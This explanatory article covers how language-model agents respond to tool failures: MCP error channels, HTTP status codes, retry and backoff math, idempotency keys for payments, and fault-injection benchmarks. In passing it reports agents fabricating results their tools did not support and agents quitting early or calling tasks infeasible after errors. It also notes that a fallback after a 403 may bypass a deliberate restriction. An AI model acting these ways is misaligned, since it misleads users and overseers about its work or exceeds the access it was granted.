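# How language-model agents respond to tool errors, timeouts and rate limits

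## What happens when an agent's tool call fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling outside software, such as a search engine, database, calendar or payment service. Each request, or tool call, is a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read.

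Tools fail for the same reasons that other networked software fails. Servers go down for maintenance, services reject clients that send too many requests, passwords expire, and replies get lost on the way back. Ordinary programs handle these failures with rules that a programmer wrote in advance. In an agent, the model reads the error message and largely decides whether to repeat the call, wait, change the arguments, try another tool, tell the user or give up. An agent that gives up after a one-second outage leaves a feasible task undone, and one that repeats a payment may charge a customer twice. An agent may also fabricate, asserting a specific result that its tools did not support.

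### One failed call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The model writes a call to a weather tool with "New York" as the location. The harness sends the request to the weather service, receives a line or two of text with the temperature and conditions, and adds it to the conversation. The harness then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either makes another call or answers the user.

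If the weather service is down, the loop runs the same way, except that the returned text describes an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, stress that the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. They call the first request that contains a failed result the "decision step". The model then has four options: repeat the call, change its arguments, try a different tool, or stop calling tools and write a reply.

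A model produces only text and tool calls, so it can wait before retrying only if the harness provides a tool that pauses, such as a shell command, or delays the next call for it. If a tool hangs, the model can't act until something ends the call. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that client software set a time limit on tool calls.

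MCP also lays down how a tool reports failure. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, defines two channels:

- A *tool execution error* is an ordinary result with a flag, `isError`, set to true. It covers failures of the underlying service, invalid inputs and breaches of business rules. Its text might explain that a departure date must lie in the future. Clients should pass these errors to the model.
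- A *protocol error* covers problems with the request itself, such as a tool name that does not exist, and also server errors. Clients may pass these on, but they don't have to.

*Errors*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, says outright that the model never sees protocol errors, the second channel. Whether a model finds out that one of its tools has disappeared can therefore depend on the client's code. Earlier wording of the standard listed invalid arguments among the protocol errors, but a later change moved all argument errors into flagged results, where the model can read them and try again.

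The `isError` flag marks a tool call as failed, but any information about the cause or the fix has to come from the error text. In one example from the developer documentation, a model asks for a note called "drafts", which doesn't exist, and the error text lists the notes that do, so the model can pick a valid name. In a companion example, an attempt to delete the same missing note returns the same flag, but the text says only that the note doesn't exist.

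### The main failures and the sensible response

Most web services report failures through HTTP status codes, three-digit numbers that accompany each reply. Codes in the 400s mean that the client seems to have made a mistake, and codes in the 500s mean that the server has a problem. To decide whether to retry, an agent needs to know whether the failure is transient, so that the same call may work later, or persistent, so that repeating it will not help. The division between 400s and 500s does not settle this. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *4xx Client Error*, ask servers to state whether a 400-class condition is temporary or permanent, but real services may not always do so.

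| Failure | Usual meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Bad Request | The request is malformed or a value is invalid | Correct the arguments, then call again |
| 401 Unauthorized | The service has not established who is asking | Log in if the user has provided for that; otherwise stop and report |
| 403 Forbidden | The service knows who is asking and refuses | Stop and tell the user |
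| 404 Not Found | The address is wrong or the record does not exist | Check the identifier, look elsewhere, or report that nothing was there |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has hit a rate limit | Wait for the stated time, then repeat; if the wait is too long, switch or report |
| 500 Internal Server Error | Something unspecified broke in the server | Repeat a read a few times with pauses, then switch or report; check a write before any repeat |
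| 503 Service Unavailable | Overload or maintenance | Wait and repeat; switch or report if the outage lasts |
| Timeout | No answer arrived in the time allowed | Repeat a read; check a write before any repeat |
| Tool removed | The tool is no longer on offer | Use another tool or report |

"Switch" here means a fallback: reaching the same goal through another tool or data source.

Woo and colleagues sort errors into four kinds and give a correct action for three: repeat the call after a transient error, correct the value after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one, such as a denied permission. Their fourth kind, ambiguous errors, includes missing files. A 404 from a customer lookup belongs there too, because the agent may have mistyped the customer number or the customer may not exist. In the second case, "no such customer" could be the right answer to the user's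 question.

The 401 and 403 codes are easy to confuse. MDN's *HTTP response status codes* explains that a 401 means "unauthenticated", although its official name is "Unauthorized", while a 403 means the server has identified the client and refuses the request anyway. Logging in again might fix a 401. After a 403, even a fallback is questionable, because another route to the same data may bypass a restriction that somebody set deliberately.

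When a service rejects a call because of a rate limit, it can specify how long to wait, but that information may not reach the model in a usable form. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the 429 code and lets the server include a waiting time in an optional Retry-After header. According to http.dev's *Retry-After*, the header can contain either a number of seconds or an absolute date, and a model without a clock cannot turn a date into a delay. The harness may also leave the header out of the result it passes to the model. In Nottingham and Fielding's example, the header specifies 3,600 seconds, while the page text mentions a limit of 50 requests per hour and advises the visitor to try again soon. A harness that forwards only the page text would omit the exact waiting time.

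Some rate limits do not clear with time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark that subjects agents to simulated outages, separates a soft limit (an ordinary 429) from a hard one, where the provider has suspended the account and a retry cannot succeed. Nottingham and Fielding also allow an overloaded server to drop connections instead of returning a 429, which makes a rate limit look like a network fault.

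MCP servers may change their list of tools while an agent is working, and they can notify clients that have asked for such updates. If the model calls a tool that has been removed, the specification's example reply is error −32602 with the message "Unknown tool". The developer documentation lists the same code for invalid parameters. A client that checks only the code could therefore treat a missing tool as a badly formed argument and prompt the model to correct a call that would still fail.

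### Who makes the retry

Software other than the model can also retry a failed call. The lowest layer that can do so is the client library, the code that sends web requests. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016) describes automatic retries, in which the library resends a request without any action by the user, for instance after a connection drops.

The harness sits above the library, and different harnesses handle failed calls differently. According to Woo and colleagues, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has its own retry component. The OpenAI Agents SDK converts a tool's exception into a message to the model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach a hook that adds context after a failed call. The model has to decide how to handle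 a failure only when these layers are absent or haven't resolved it.

Only the failures that the lower layers did not fix reach the model, so the same model can look patient in one product and hasty in another. Retries also multiply across layers. If the library makes three attempts per request, the harness runs the tool three times, and the model makes the call three times, the service receives 27 requests. The model would have a record of only three. Under a rate limit, sending that many requests is close to the worst possible response.

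Hidden retries can also do damage when a tool call appears to succeed. GitHub user F7502 reported that Resty, an HTTP client library, had automatically resent a POST request, the type that typically creates something new, and that this caused problems in the user's system. In an agent built on such a library, the model could receive one success response even though the service carried out the action twice.

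### A payment that times out

How risky it is to repeat a call depends on whether the call changes anything. The standard test is whether the request is idempotent, which MDN's *Idempotent* defines as having the same intended effect on the server whether it is sent once or several times. Read-only requests are idempotent, as are the HTTP methods PUT and DELETE. POST and PATCH requests are not guaranteed to be.

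Suppose an agent must charge a customer $40 for an invoice. It calls the payment tool and the provider takes the money, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. After thirty seconds, the harness reports a timeout. The model sees the error but doesn't know that the payment went through. According to an IETF draft standard, a client in this situation cannot tell whether its request took effect.

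If the model just calls the tool again, the tool charges the customer a second time, for a total of $80. The second charge is a *duplicate effect*, an action carried out more often than the task required. To avoid this, the agent can do a *read-back*, which means querying the provider for payments against that invoice before repeating the call. If it finds one, it finishes without charging the customer again. A read-back can still miss a payment that the provider is processing at the time of the query.

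The other protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client sends with the write. The service carries out the action at most once per key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* gives the example of a payment request that fails because the connection breaks. The client resends the request with the same key, and the customer pays only once. *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, describes the same guarantee after a timeout.

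An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if both attempts use the same key. If the harness generates a new key for every tool call, a retry by the library is safe, but a retry by the model counts as a new payment. Reusing a key can also repeat an old failure. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API saves the status and body of the first response under the key and returns them for later requests with that key, even if the response was a 500 error. An agent that keeps retrying with that key will keep receiving the saved 500 after the server has recovered.

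### How researchers make tools fail on purpose

Real outages come at inconvenient times and rarely repeat, so most experiments use fault injection, in which researchers make a tool fail at a chosen point and record what the agent does. They usually do this with a wrapper, a thin layer of code between the model and the tool. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo) uses a wrapper that can refuse the call at once, delay the reply, never reply, or let the tool run and then corrupt its output. Corrupted output differs from a signalled failure because the agent receives no error. If a calculator returns 163 instead of 165, only a check of the value itself could reveal the mistake.

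How long a fault lasts largely determines which behaviour the test rewards. Iannillo's faults persist for the whole run, so retrying never works and the agent has to find another way or report that it failed. Gupta's injector decides separately at each tool call whether to cause a fault, with 15 to 20 percent of calls failing at the medium setting, and some of its faults clear on a retry. If each call fails independently 20 percent of the time, three attempts in a row all fail less than 1 percent of the time, so an agent that just repeats the same call will do well.

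Gupta's published pseudocode also makes blind retries look better than they are. When a recoverable fault fires, the injector returns the error message without running the tool. A timed-out booking in this benchmark has therefore never gone through, so resending it is always safe and the $40 payment above could not occur.

Studies also differ in how they score recovery, which means completing the task correctly despite the failure. They use three main methods.

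*End-state scoring* checks the records the agent leaves behind. In Gupta's travel tasks, for example, the agent passes if the right flight shows a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. It is hard for an agent to pass this test by falsely claiming success, but the test catches a duplicated action only if it counts how often the action happened.

*Next-action scoring* grades the model's first action after an error. Woo and colleagues use it to compare different presentations of the same failure from an identical starting point. The method isolates the decision well, but researchers must decide in advance which action is correct. In Woo and colleagues' controlled tasks, the correct response to a transient error is to repeat the call, though they note that in practice this is appropriate only when repeating it is safe.

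*Final-answer scoring* compares what the agent tells the user with a known correct answer. It can count a run as a recovery even when the agent never encountered the failure. Iannillo's tasks, for example, were simple, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and in every run that ended correctly despite a hanging tool, the agent had done the sum itself without calling that tool.

Only the last method can distinguish fabrication from honest failure, in which the agent says it could not get the result or states no result. An agent that admits it couldn't look up an exchange rate may leave the same records as one that makes up a rate.

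## What theory says an agent can work out from a failed call

After a failed call, an agent has to judge from the error message and its record of earlier attempts whether another attempt is worth making, how long to wait first and, if the call was a write, whether the service carried it out despite the error. It can work out when to stop retrying with a short probability calculation. Writes are harder, because sometimes the agent cannot find out in time, however often it checks, whether the action is still going to happen.

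### When to stop retrying

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a search tool returns a vague error. The agent estimates a 70 percent chance that the failure is transient, in which case each retry has a 50 percent chance of working. If the failure is persistent, retries never work.

A failed retry is evidence of a persistent failure, because a persistent failure makes every retry fail and a transient one makes only half of them fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the failure is transient after *n* failed retries is:

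0.7 × 0.5ⁿ ÷ (0.7 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.3)

After one failed retry this gives 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54 percent. The chance that the next retry works is half of that.

| Failed retries so far | Probability that the failure is transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% |
| 2 | 37% | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% |

Whether to continue also depends on the value of the result, *V*. Let *c* be the value lost to one more retry through tokens, time and load on the service. Let *p* be the current probability that the failure is transient, and *q* the chance that a retry works if it is. One more retry gains *p* × *q* × *V* on average, so the agent should retry while that exceeds *c*. Because *p* falls with every failure, no later retry will be worthwhile if the next one isn't, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

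The agent in the example should retry up to four times if a retry costs a tenth of what the result is worth, and up to twice if it costs a fifth. Having a fallback also lowers the limit, because *V* is then only how much more the original tool's result is worth than the fallback's. If a retry costs a tenth of what the original result is worth and the fallback is worth 60 percent as much as that result, the limit drops from four retries to two.

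The agent should base the 70 percent starting estimate on the error itself where possible. AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* recommends failing fast when the client can tell that the cause is not transient. After a 403, for example, even the first retry is probably not worth making. But Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* notes that in systems where new data takes time to spread between servers, a call that returns a client error can succeed a moment later. An agent that gets a 404 for a customer record it created one second ago therefore has more reason to retry than one looking up an old customer number.

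Rules of thumb about when to give up differ partly because they assume different values of *q*. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) treated two or more failures of the same file transfer as a sign that something needed repair. It assumed failures were rare, so a second attempt would nearly always work. With *q* at 99 percent, a single failed retry cuts the probability of a transient failure from 70 percent to about 2 percent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, used a harness that retried certain failed calls twice, after waits of one and two seconds, and then left the decision to the agent rather than treating the fault as permanent. That is reasonable if *q* is closer to 50 percent, because two failed retries then still leave a 37 percent chance that the failure is transient.

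The calculation also assumes that a failed retry doesn't make the next one less likely to work. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) drops this assumption for whole attempts at a task, each made up of several tool calls. In its model, a failed attempt contaminates the context for the attempts that follow. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and each later one with probability *p*₁, the chance of success within *K* attempts is:

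*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

If the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and later ones have 30 percent, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for three independent attempts at 50 percent. This difference matters most when the model has to write new arguments or a new plan. An identical search request is less affected, since the search server never sees the model's context.

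An agent that counts only its own tokens and time will set *c* too low. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because the client takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances, which can prolong an overload. To limit the extra load, the AWS client library gives each client a pool of retry tokens. Once the client has used them up, it can retry only at a fixed rate.

### How long to wait

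A retry sent immediately after a failure will often meet the same conditions. The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which the client waits longer after each failure, typically doubling the wait. Ignoring the time the calls take, waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds mean the retries go out 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first failure. If the fault lasts two seconds, the second retry gets through. If the service is overloaded, the growing gaps reduce the load.

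Doubling the wait after each failure doesn't help much when many clients fail at once, because they all retry together. Stripe calls this the thundering herd problem and recommends *jitter*, a random addition to each wait. Brooker writes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most AWS client libraries now support both exponential backoff and jitter, so a harness built on them may back off without the model deciding to.

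Backoff works poorly against a fixed rate limit. If a service blocks the agent for 60 seconds, the retries at 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds all fail, and the sixth, at 63 seconds, is the first that can succeed. Many clients also cap the wait between retries. With a cap of 10 seconds, the first retry that can succeed is the ninth, at 65 seconds. A client that reads a stated waiting time of 60 seconds needs only one retry.

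The wasted retries can also mislead the agent. Under the earlier formula, four failures reduce the probability of a transient failure from 70 to 13 percent, so the agent might give up after 15 seconds, with 45 seconds left until the limit clears. The formula wrongly assumes that each retry has a 50 percent chance of working if the failure is transient. During the block, a retry would fail whether the problem was transient or persistent, so its failure provides no evidence about which it is.

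For this reason, an agent does better to wait for the stated time than to keep retrying. A stated time also lets the agent decide in advance whether the wait is acceptable. Most users would probably accept a minute's delay, but the 3,600 seconds in Nottingham and Fielding's example would usually be a reason to switch tools or report the problem. If several agents share one account, each should add a small random delay (jitter) to the stated time, or they may retry together and hit the limit again.

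### What a timeout leaves open

Retrying a read unnecessarily wastes a little time and capacity, but retrying a write may repeat the action. The agent can learn very little about that risk from a timeout, which means only that the client stopped waiting. The Amazon Builders' Library describes choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1 percent, and setting the time limit from the service's past response times. At that setting, about one request in a thousand times out even though the service is working normally.

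*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) models a write as having five possible outcomes: the service never executes it, executes it before the client checks, executes it later, executes only part of it, or executes it more than once. Two outcomes are *observation-equivalent* for a given response if that response is equally likely under both, and if every query made before the write becomes visible returns the same result under both. A timeout looks the same whether the request was lost, the service executed it but the reply was lost, or the request is still in flight. An HTTP 500 error can also occur whether or not the write happened.

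A read-back can often identify a write that has already gone through. It can't distinguish a request that disappeared from one that is still in flight. Take the $40 invoice again, with a payment service that doesn't accept idempotency keys:

- 12:00:00: The agent sends the charge.
- 12:00:30: The call times out.
- 12:00:35: The agent lists payments for the invoice and finds none.
- 12:00:40: The agent sends the charge again, and it succeeds.

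If the original request never reached the provider, the customer has paid $40, as intended. But if it was in a queue and the provider processes it at 12:02:00, the customer pays $80. The agent's conversation is identical in both cases up to the second charge, so a more capable model would have had no additional information to use. In Li's benchmark, LIMBO, frontier models produced duplicates in 56 percent of episodes with a late request.

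### Why checking cannot guarantee a single charge

Li's Proposition 1 generalises the example. It concerns a non-idempotent write that times out on a service without idempotency keys. A *recovery policy* is any rule that chooses the agent's next action from what the agent has observed, and the *read lag* is the time a completed write takes to show up in queries. Suppose a policy always completes the task within some time *T* when the original request never executes. Then the policy is certain to produce a duplicate if the original executes more than *T* plus the read lag after the timeout.

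The proof compares two situations. In the first, the original request is permanently lost, so the policy must resend it by time *T* to complete the task. In the second, the original is still in flight and will execute after *T*. Until it executes and becomes visible, every query returns the same result as in the first situation. Since the policy depends only on observations, it resends the request here too. The original then executes, so the action happens twice.

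Randomising retries doesn't avoid the problem. By the same reasoning, an agent that resends 60 percent of the requests that disappeared will also resend 60 percent of those that are very late. The agent can avoid duplicates by never resending, but then the task stays undone whenever the original request has disappeared. A slow read-back adds another risk of duplication, because a payment that went through before the retry may not yet appear in the list.

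The proof assumes that queries reveal only completed writes and that the original request can execute arbitrarily late. A better status query would remove the problem. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) simulates a lookup that detects pending requests and returns "not executed" only after a request has permanently failed, so a retry after that answer is safe. A human operator with access to the provider's internal queue could supply the same information. Paying through a different provider would not help, because the original charge could still go through at the first one.

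Checking is also sufficient when the delay has a known limit. Suppose the provider guarantees that a request will execute within 90 seconds of the timeout or not at all, and that its payment list lags by at most 20 seconds. The agent can wait 110 seconds, read the list, and charge again only if the payment is missing. Waiting 20 seconds would not be enough, because the lag starts when the payment goes through and the agent doesn't know when that is. Li notes that few APIs document a limit on the delay. If the agent guesses the limit, a request that takes longer can still produce a duplicate charge.

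### How idempotency keys solve the problem

An agent can fairly easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by resending until the service confirms it. Performing it exactly once is harder, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains. Li's Proposition 2 shows that idempotency keys are sufficient if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome when it receives the key again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent that resends the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement then performs the action exactly once, whichever of the five outcomes the original request had.

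The proof has two steps. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any copy still in flight, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps resending until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one copy takes effect.

In the $40 example, suppose both charges carry the key "invoice-1041". The second charge succeeds at 12:00:40. When the original reaches the front of the queue at 12:02:00, the provider recognises the key and doesn't charge again, so the customer pays $40.

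Liu and colleagues turn these ideas into a rule for when an agent may retry. Either a valid key must protect the retry, or the evidence must rule out every possibility in which the original has taken effect or still could. Applied to the $40 charge after a timeout and an empty read-back, their scoring gives these totals:

| Agent's next step | Original disappeared | Original still in flight | Original went through but is not listed yet |
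|---|---|---|---|
| Charge again with the original key | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Charge again with a new key | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Do not charge again | $0 | $40 | $40 |

This rule is stricter than weighing expected benefits against expected harms. It forbids an unprotected retry even when a duplicate is very unlikely, and it counts the retry as unjustified even if it turns out well. That is sensible for a large bank transfer but seems too strict for a support ticket, where an agent that is 95 percent sure the first request was lost might reasonably risk a duplicate that somebody can close in a minute.

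The guarantee also requires the first attempt to carry the key, because a key added on the retry can't protect an original sent without one. The service must still have the key stored when the retry arrives. Liu and colleagues assume it keeps keys for 24 hours, while Amazon Pay stores them indefinitely. Amazon Pay also returns an error if a request reuses a key with different values, so an agent can't change the amount when it retries with the same key.

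*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a block of time. If a harness recalculated such a key for each attempt, a retry in the next block would get a new key and lose its protection. Two identical charges that the user intended could also get the same key if they fell in the same block.

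Proposition 2 also assumes that the service eventually acknowledges the request. Stripe breaks that assumption when it replays a saved 500 error, because resending with the same key never produces a success. An agent with a limited number of retries may also have to stop before it gets an answer. The key still prevents a duplicate, but the agent doesn't know whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, demonstrated this by crashing an agent's runtime after an action had taken effect but before the runtime had recorded it. With keys in use and the post-crash check turned off, there were no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases. A read-back is therefore still useful for telling the user what happened.

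### Roots in distributed systems

The *end-to-end argument* of Saltzer and colleagues long predates language-model agents. It holds that a communication system cannot fully provide certain functions, such as suppressing duplicates, without help from the applications at either end. A network can discard copies it created itself, but it treats an application's second request as a new message. Saltzer and colleagues also noted that an apparent crash may be only a lost or long-delayed acknowledgement, in which case the retry is a duplicate. In an agent, only a layer that can match two tool calls to the same invoice can give both calls the same key.

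Xu cites RIFL and Helland's work on idempotence for the idea of giving each operation a stable identity so that repeats are safe. RIFL records the identity and result of each request so that a storage system can carry it out exactly once. Brooker (2014) suspected that no general method could make every kind of side effect happen exactly once, and called idempotence the simplest solution that works well in practice.

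Agents often can't tell whether a tool offers this protection. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, worked out what a tool must reveal or support to rule out duplicates and similar faults. They found that the standard labels MCP servers can attach to their tools could not fully express any of these required capabilities.

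## Benchmarks that compare task success with and without tool failures

The most direct way to measure how much tool failures reduce task success is to run an agent on the same tasks with working tools and with injected faults, then compare the results. The size of the drop depends partly on how well the agent handles failures, but also on how many runs encounter a fault and whether the agent could have done anything about it.

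### How many runs meet a fault

If each tool call fails independently with probability *f*, a task that takes *n* calls meets at least one fault with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a fault rate of 10 percent per call, the chance of at least one fault is 19 percent for a two-call task, 52 percent for a seven-call task, and 88 percent for a twenty-call task.

In a benchmark of short tasks, many runs have no failed calls, so the average drop in success understates the drop among runs that do. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of seven-call tasks with working tools and 80 percent when each call has a 10 percent chance of failing. The 48 percent of runs with no failed calls should still succeed 90 percent of the time, so the rest must succeed only 71 percent of the time to bring the average to 80. That is a drop of 19 points, almost twice the average drop of 10.

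The formula assumes that faults occur at random. During an hours-long outage, a task that needs the broken server will encounter the fault whether it makes one call or ten.

### Faults that a retry can cure

Gupta tested random faults on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. The study used two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures before trying again. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024. The study covers 1,280 episodes, counting reworded versions of the tasks and repeat runs.

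Gupta defined light, medium and heavy fault levels but compared only the medium level with a fault-free control. Only half of the faults at that level are timeouts or ordinary rate limits. The rest change the data, for example by cutting a reply short or returning stale records. Suspended accounts appear only at the heavy level, so no agent faced a hard rate limit.

The benchmark's results differ widely on how much these faults matter. One chart shows reliability falling by 7.5 percent for ReAct and 10 percent for Reflexion. A separate test of individual fault types shows almost no fall. Agents facing the full mixture of faults passed 96.25 percent of episodes, compared with a fault-free figure of 96.88 percent reported elsewhere in the paper. Gupta does not reconcile the two results.

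That separate test is also the source of Gupta's claim that rate limits do the most damage. Each fault type had 80 episodes, so the pass rates convert to small counts:

| Faults switched on | Pass rate | Episodes passed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 97.50% | 78 |
| Mixture | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 |

Task success was 2.5 points lower with rate limits than with the mixture of faults, a difference of two episodes. An agent's score can differ by that much between two fault-free runs of the same tasks.

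The benchmark can't show that agents struggle with backoff, as Gupta suggests they do. Its injector decides whether each call fails independently of earlier calls, so an immediate retry is just as likely to work after a 429 as after a timeout, and waiting doesn't improve the odds. If the gap between the two errors is real, it must come from how the models respond to the two error messages. That would fit Gupta's observation that some agents abandoned a task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying.

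Browser agents' task success fell far more under faults that a page reload was meant to fix. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, placed a proxy between the agent's browser and the website so that they could break pages without altering the agent or the site. Their network error delays the page by ten seconds, then shows an error page, and their server error returns a 500 code. They ran GPT-4o on three existing sets of web tasks: WebArena (660 tasks on simulated sites), REAL (112 tasks on replicas of popular sites) and WebVoyager (643 tasks on live sites). They then repeated the runs with faults, adding an instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

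| Tasks | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, many agents quit early, and the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 under either fault. Kara and colleagues found that agents facing a network error immediately reported the task as infeasible. The refresh instruction roughly doubled success after network errors on WebArena, so the agent was capable of some of the tasks it had failed. After network errors on REAL, the instruction didn't help, and the agent took three times as many steps and still failed.

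The WebVoyager figures warrant more caution. The paper's results table shows success after server errors recovering almost completely, from 30 to 41 percent, but the text puts the same gain at 0.25 percent. The WebVoyager agent also had a built-in fallback of going to Google when a page failed. This gave it another route after a server error, which probably explains why server errors reduced its success much less than network errors did.

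These drops are many times larger than Gupta's, at least partly because the settings differ. Gupta's agents received a short error from a tool and could repeat the call, while a browser agent has to recognise an error page as an error and think of reloading it. The browser agent also failed most of its tasks before any faults were introduced, and on WebArena and REAL the faults cut its successes by more than half.

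### Faults that last

Gupta's faults usually clear by the next call. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied the opposite case. Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can cause the same kinds of fault as the ChaosLLM wrapper, from outright errors to corrupted output. Each fault also has a persistence setting:

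- A *permanent* fault hits every later call in the run.
- A *transient* fault hits one call and then clears.
- An *intermittent* fault stays in force for about four calls on average and hits each of them with a probability below 10 percent.

To choose a realistic mixture of failures, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP servers and had GPT-4o classify the failures in them. About 71 percent of the failures they used were explicit errors, and 91 percent were permanent. These shares reflect the failures people report, which are a biased sample of all failures. A developer will probably retry after a single timeout but file a bug report if a tool fails every time. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mixture a stress profile.

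The persistence settings further increased the share of permanent faults, because a permanent fault counts again at every call, while an intermittent one often ends before affecting a call. Of the 1,905 faults that affected calls, 99.5 percent were permanent and only nine were of the other two kinds, so the results provide almost no evidence about brief outages.

The experiment used 25 tasks, each using one MCP server with several tools. Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted the tasks in three agent frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, and a loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench that makes a new plan each round. Each combination of task, model and framework was run three times under each of three fault conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs received 0.

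Enabling faults lowered the mean task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. In 55 of the 450 runs with faults enabled, no fault occurred, often because the agent never called a tool. For the other 395 runs, the mean fell from 8.15 to 2.72.

Yet between 88 and 97 percent of the faulty runs "completed", depending on the model and framework. A run counted as completed if the agent stopped on its own, without running out of time, reaching its loop limit or crashing, so an agent that wrote "I'm sorry, the tool is unavailable" had completed the run. Iannillo and colleagues checked how much the unfinished runs mattered by looking only at tasks that completed both with and without faults. The score still fell by 57 percent, compared with 60 percent overall, so nearly all of the loss came from poor answers.

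It is unclear how much of that loss a better agent could have avoided. MCP-Injector drew a fault at the first tool call of a run and applied it to all tools. If the fault was a permanent error, every tool failed for the whole run, and neither a retry nor a fallback could succeed. The fall to 3.23 therefore mostly measures what these models produce without working tools, and only to a small degree how well they recover. The losses by task are consistent with this. Unit conversion, which a model can do without tools, lost 19 percent of its score, while a task that needed live data on popular games lost 97 percent.

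Lasting faults also dominate the results in *ToolMisuseBench*, which Sigdel and Baral (2026) designed to be exactly repeatable. Each of its 6,800 tasks comes with a fault plan, which might make the second call to a certain tool time out. With the same random seed, the same actions always lead to the same faults, so a researcher who changes the retry logic can be sure that any difference in results isn't due to luck. Each task also has a budget of steps, tool calls and retries. Sigdel and Baral report the share of tasks solved within 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls, so an agent can't score well by retrying endlessly.

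The benchmark's published results so far cover only three simple rule-based programs, with no language model involved. On 1,000 test tasks, each program solved 25 percent. They solved about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed tool formats and none of those with rate limits or authorization failures. Allowing 32 calls per task instead of 4 made no difference, because the programs used only about three. The zeros show that a fixed repair routine can't solve the benchmark's rate-limit and authorization tasks. It is not yet known whether a language model would do better, though it should usually stop after an authorization failure anyway.

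### Do better models or frameworks help?

Stronger models finish more tasks when tools are unreliable, at least partly because they finish more tasks in general. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its "noise" setting makes tools fail at random, changes the format of some tools and adds irrelevant events such as spam emails. In this setting, GPT-5 with high reasoning scored highest at 35.4 percent, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking at 31.2 percent, while GPT-4o scored 4.6 percent.

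GPT-5 averaged 48 percent over the five core task types without noise, but the 13-point gap between this and its score with noise can't be attributed to tool failures alone. The noise runs used a subset of 160 scenarios that may be easier or harder than the full set, and the results don't separate the effect of failed calls from that of spam emails.

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that a stronger model keeps a larger *share* of its fault-free performance when tools fail. The 120B model kept about the same share of its score as the 20B model and completed slightly fewer faulty runs, 91.1 percent against 95.6 percent. They conclude that, at least for these two models, greater scale does not improve fault tolerance. However, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.37 for the difference in the share retained. Every tool in the experiment also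 usually stayed broken, which gave the larger model little chance to show that it recovers better. In Gupta's comparison, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable, but both models were already close to the maximum.

The evidence on frameworks is a little stronger but still thin. Under faults, runs in LangChain lost about 0.9 points less than runs in the MCP-Bench loop and 0.8 points less than runs in the OpenAI SDK. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and only narrowly. The MCP-Bench loop also makes many more calls, so its runs averaged 8.6 faults, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. Gupta's simpler ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. With so few faults, chance could easily explain that gap.

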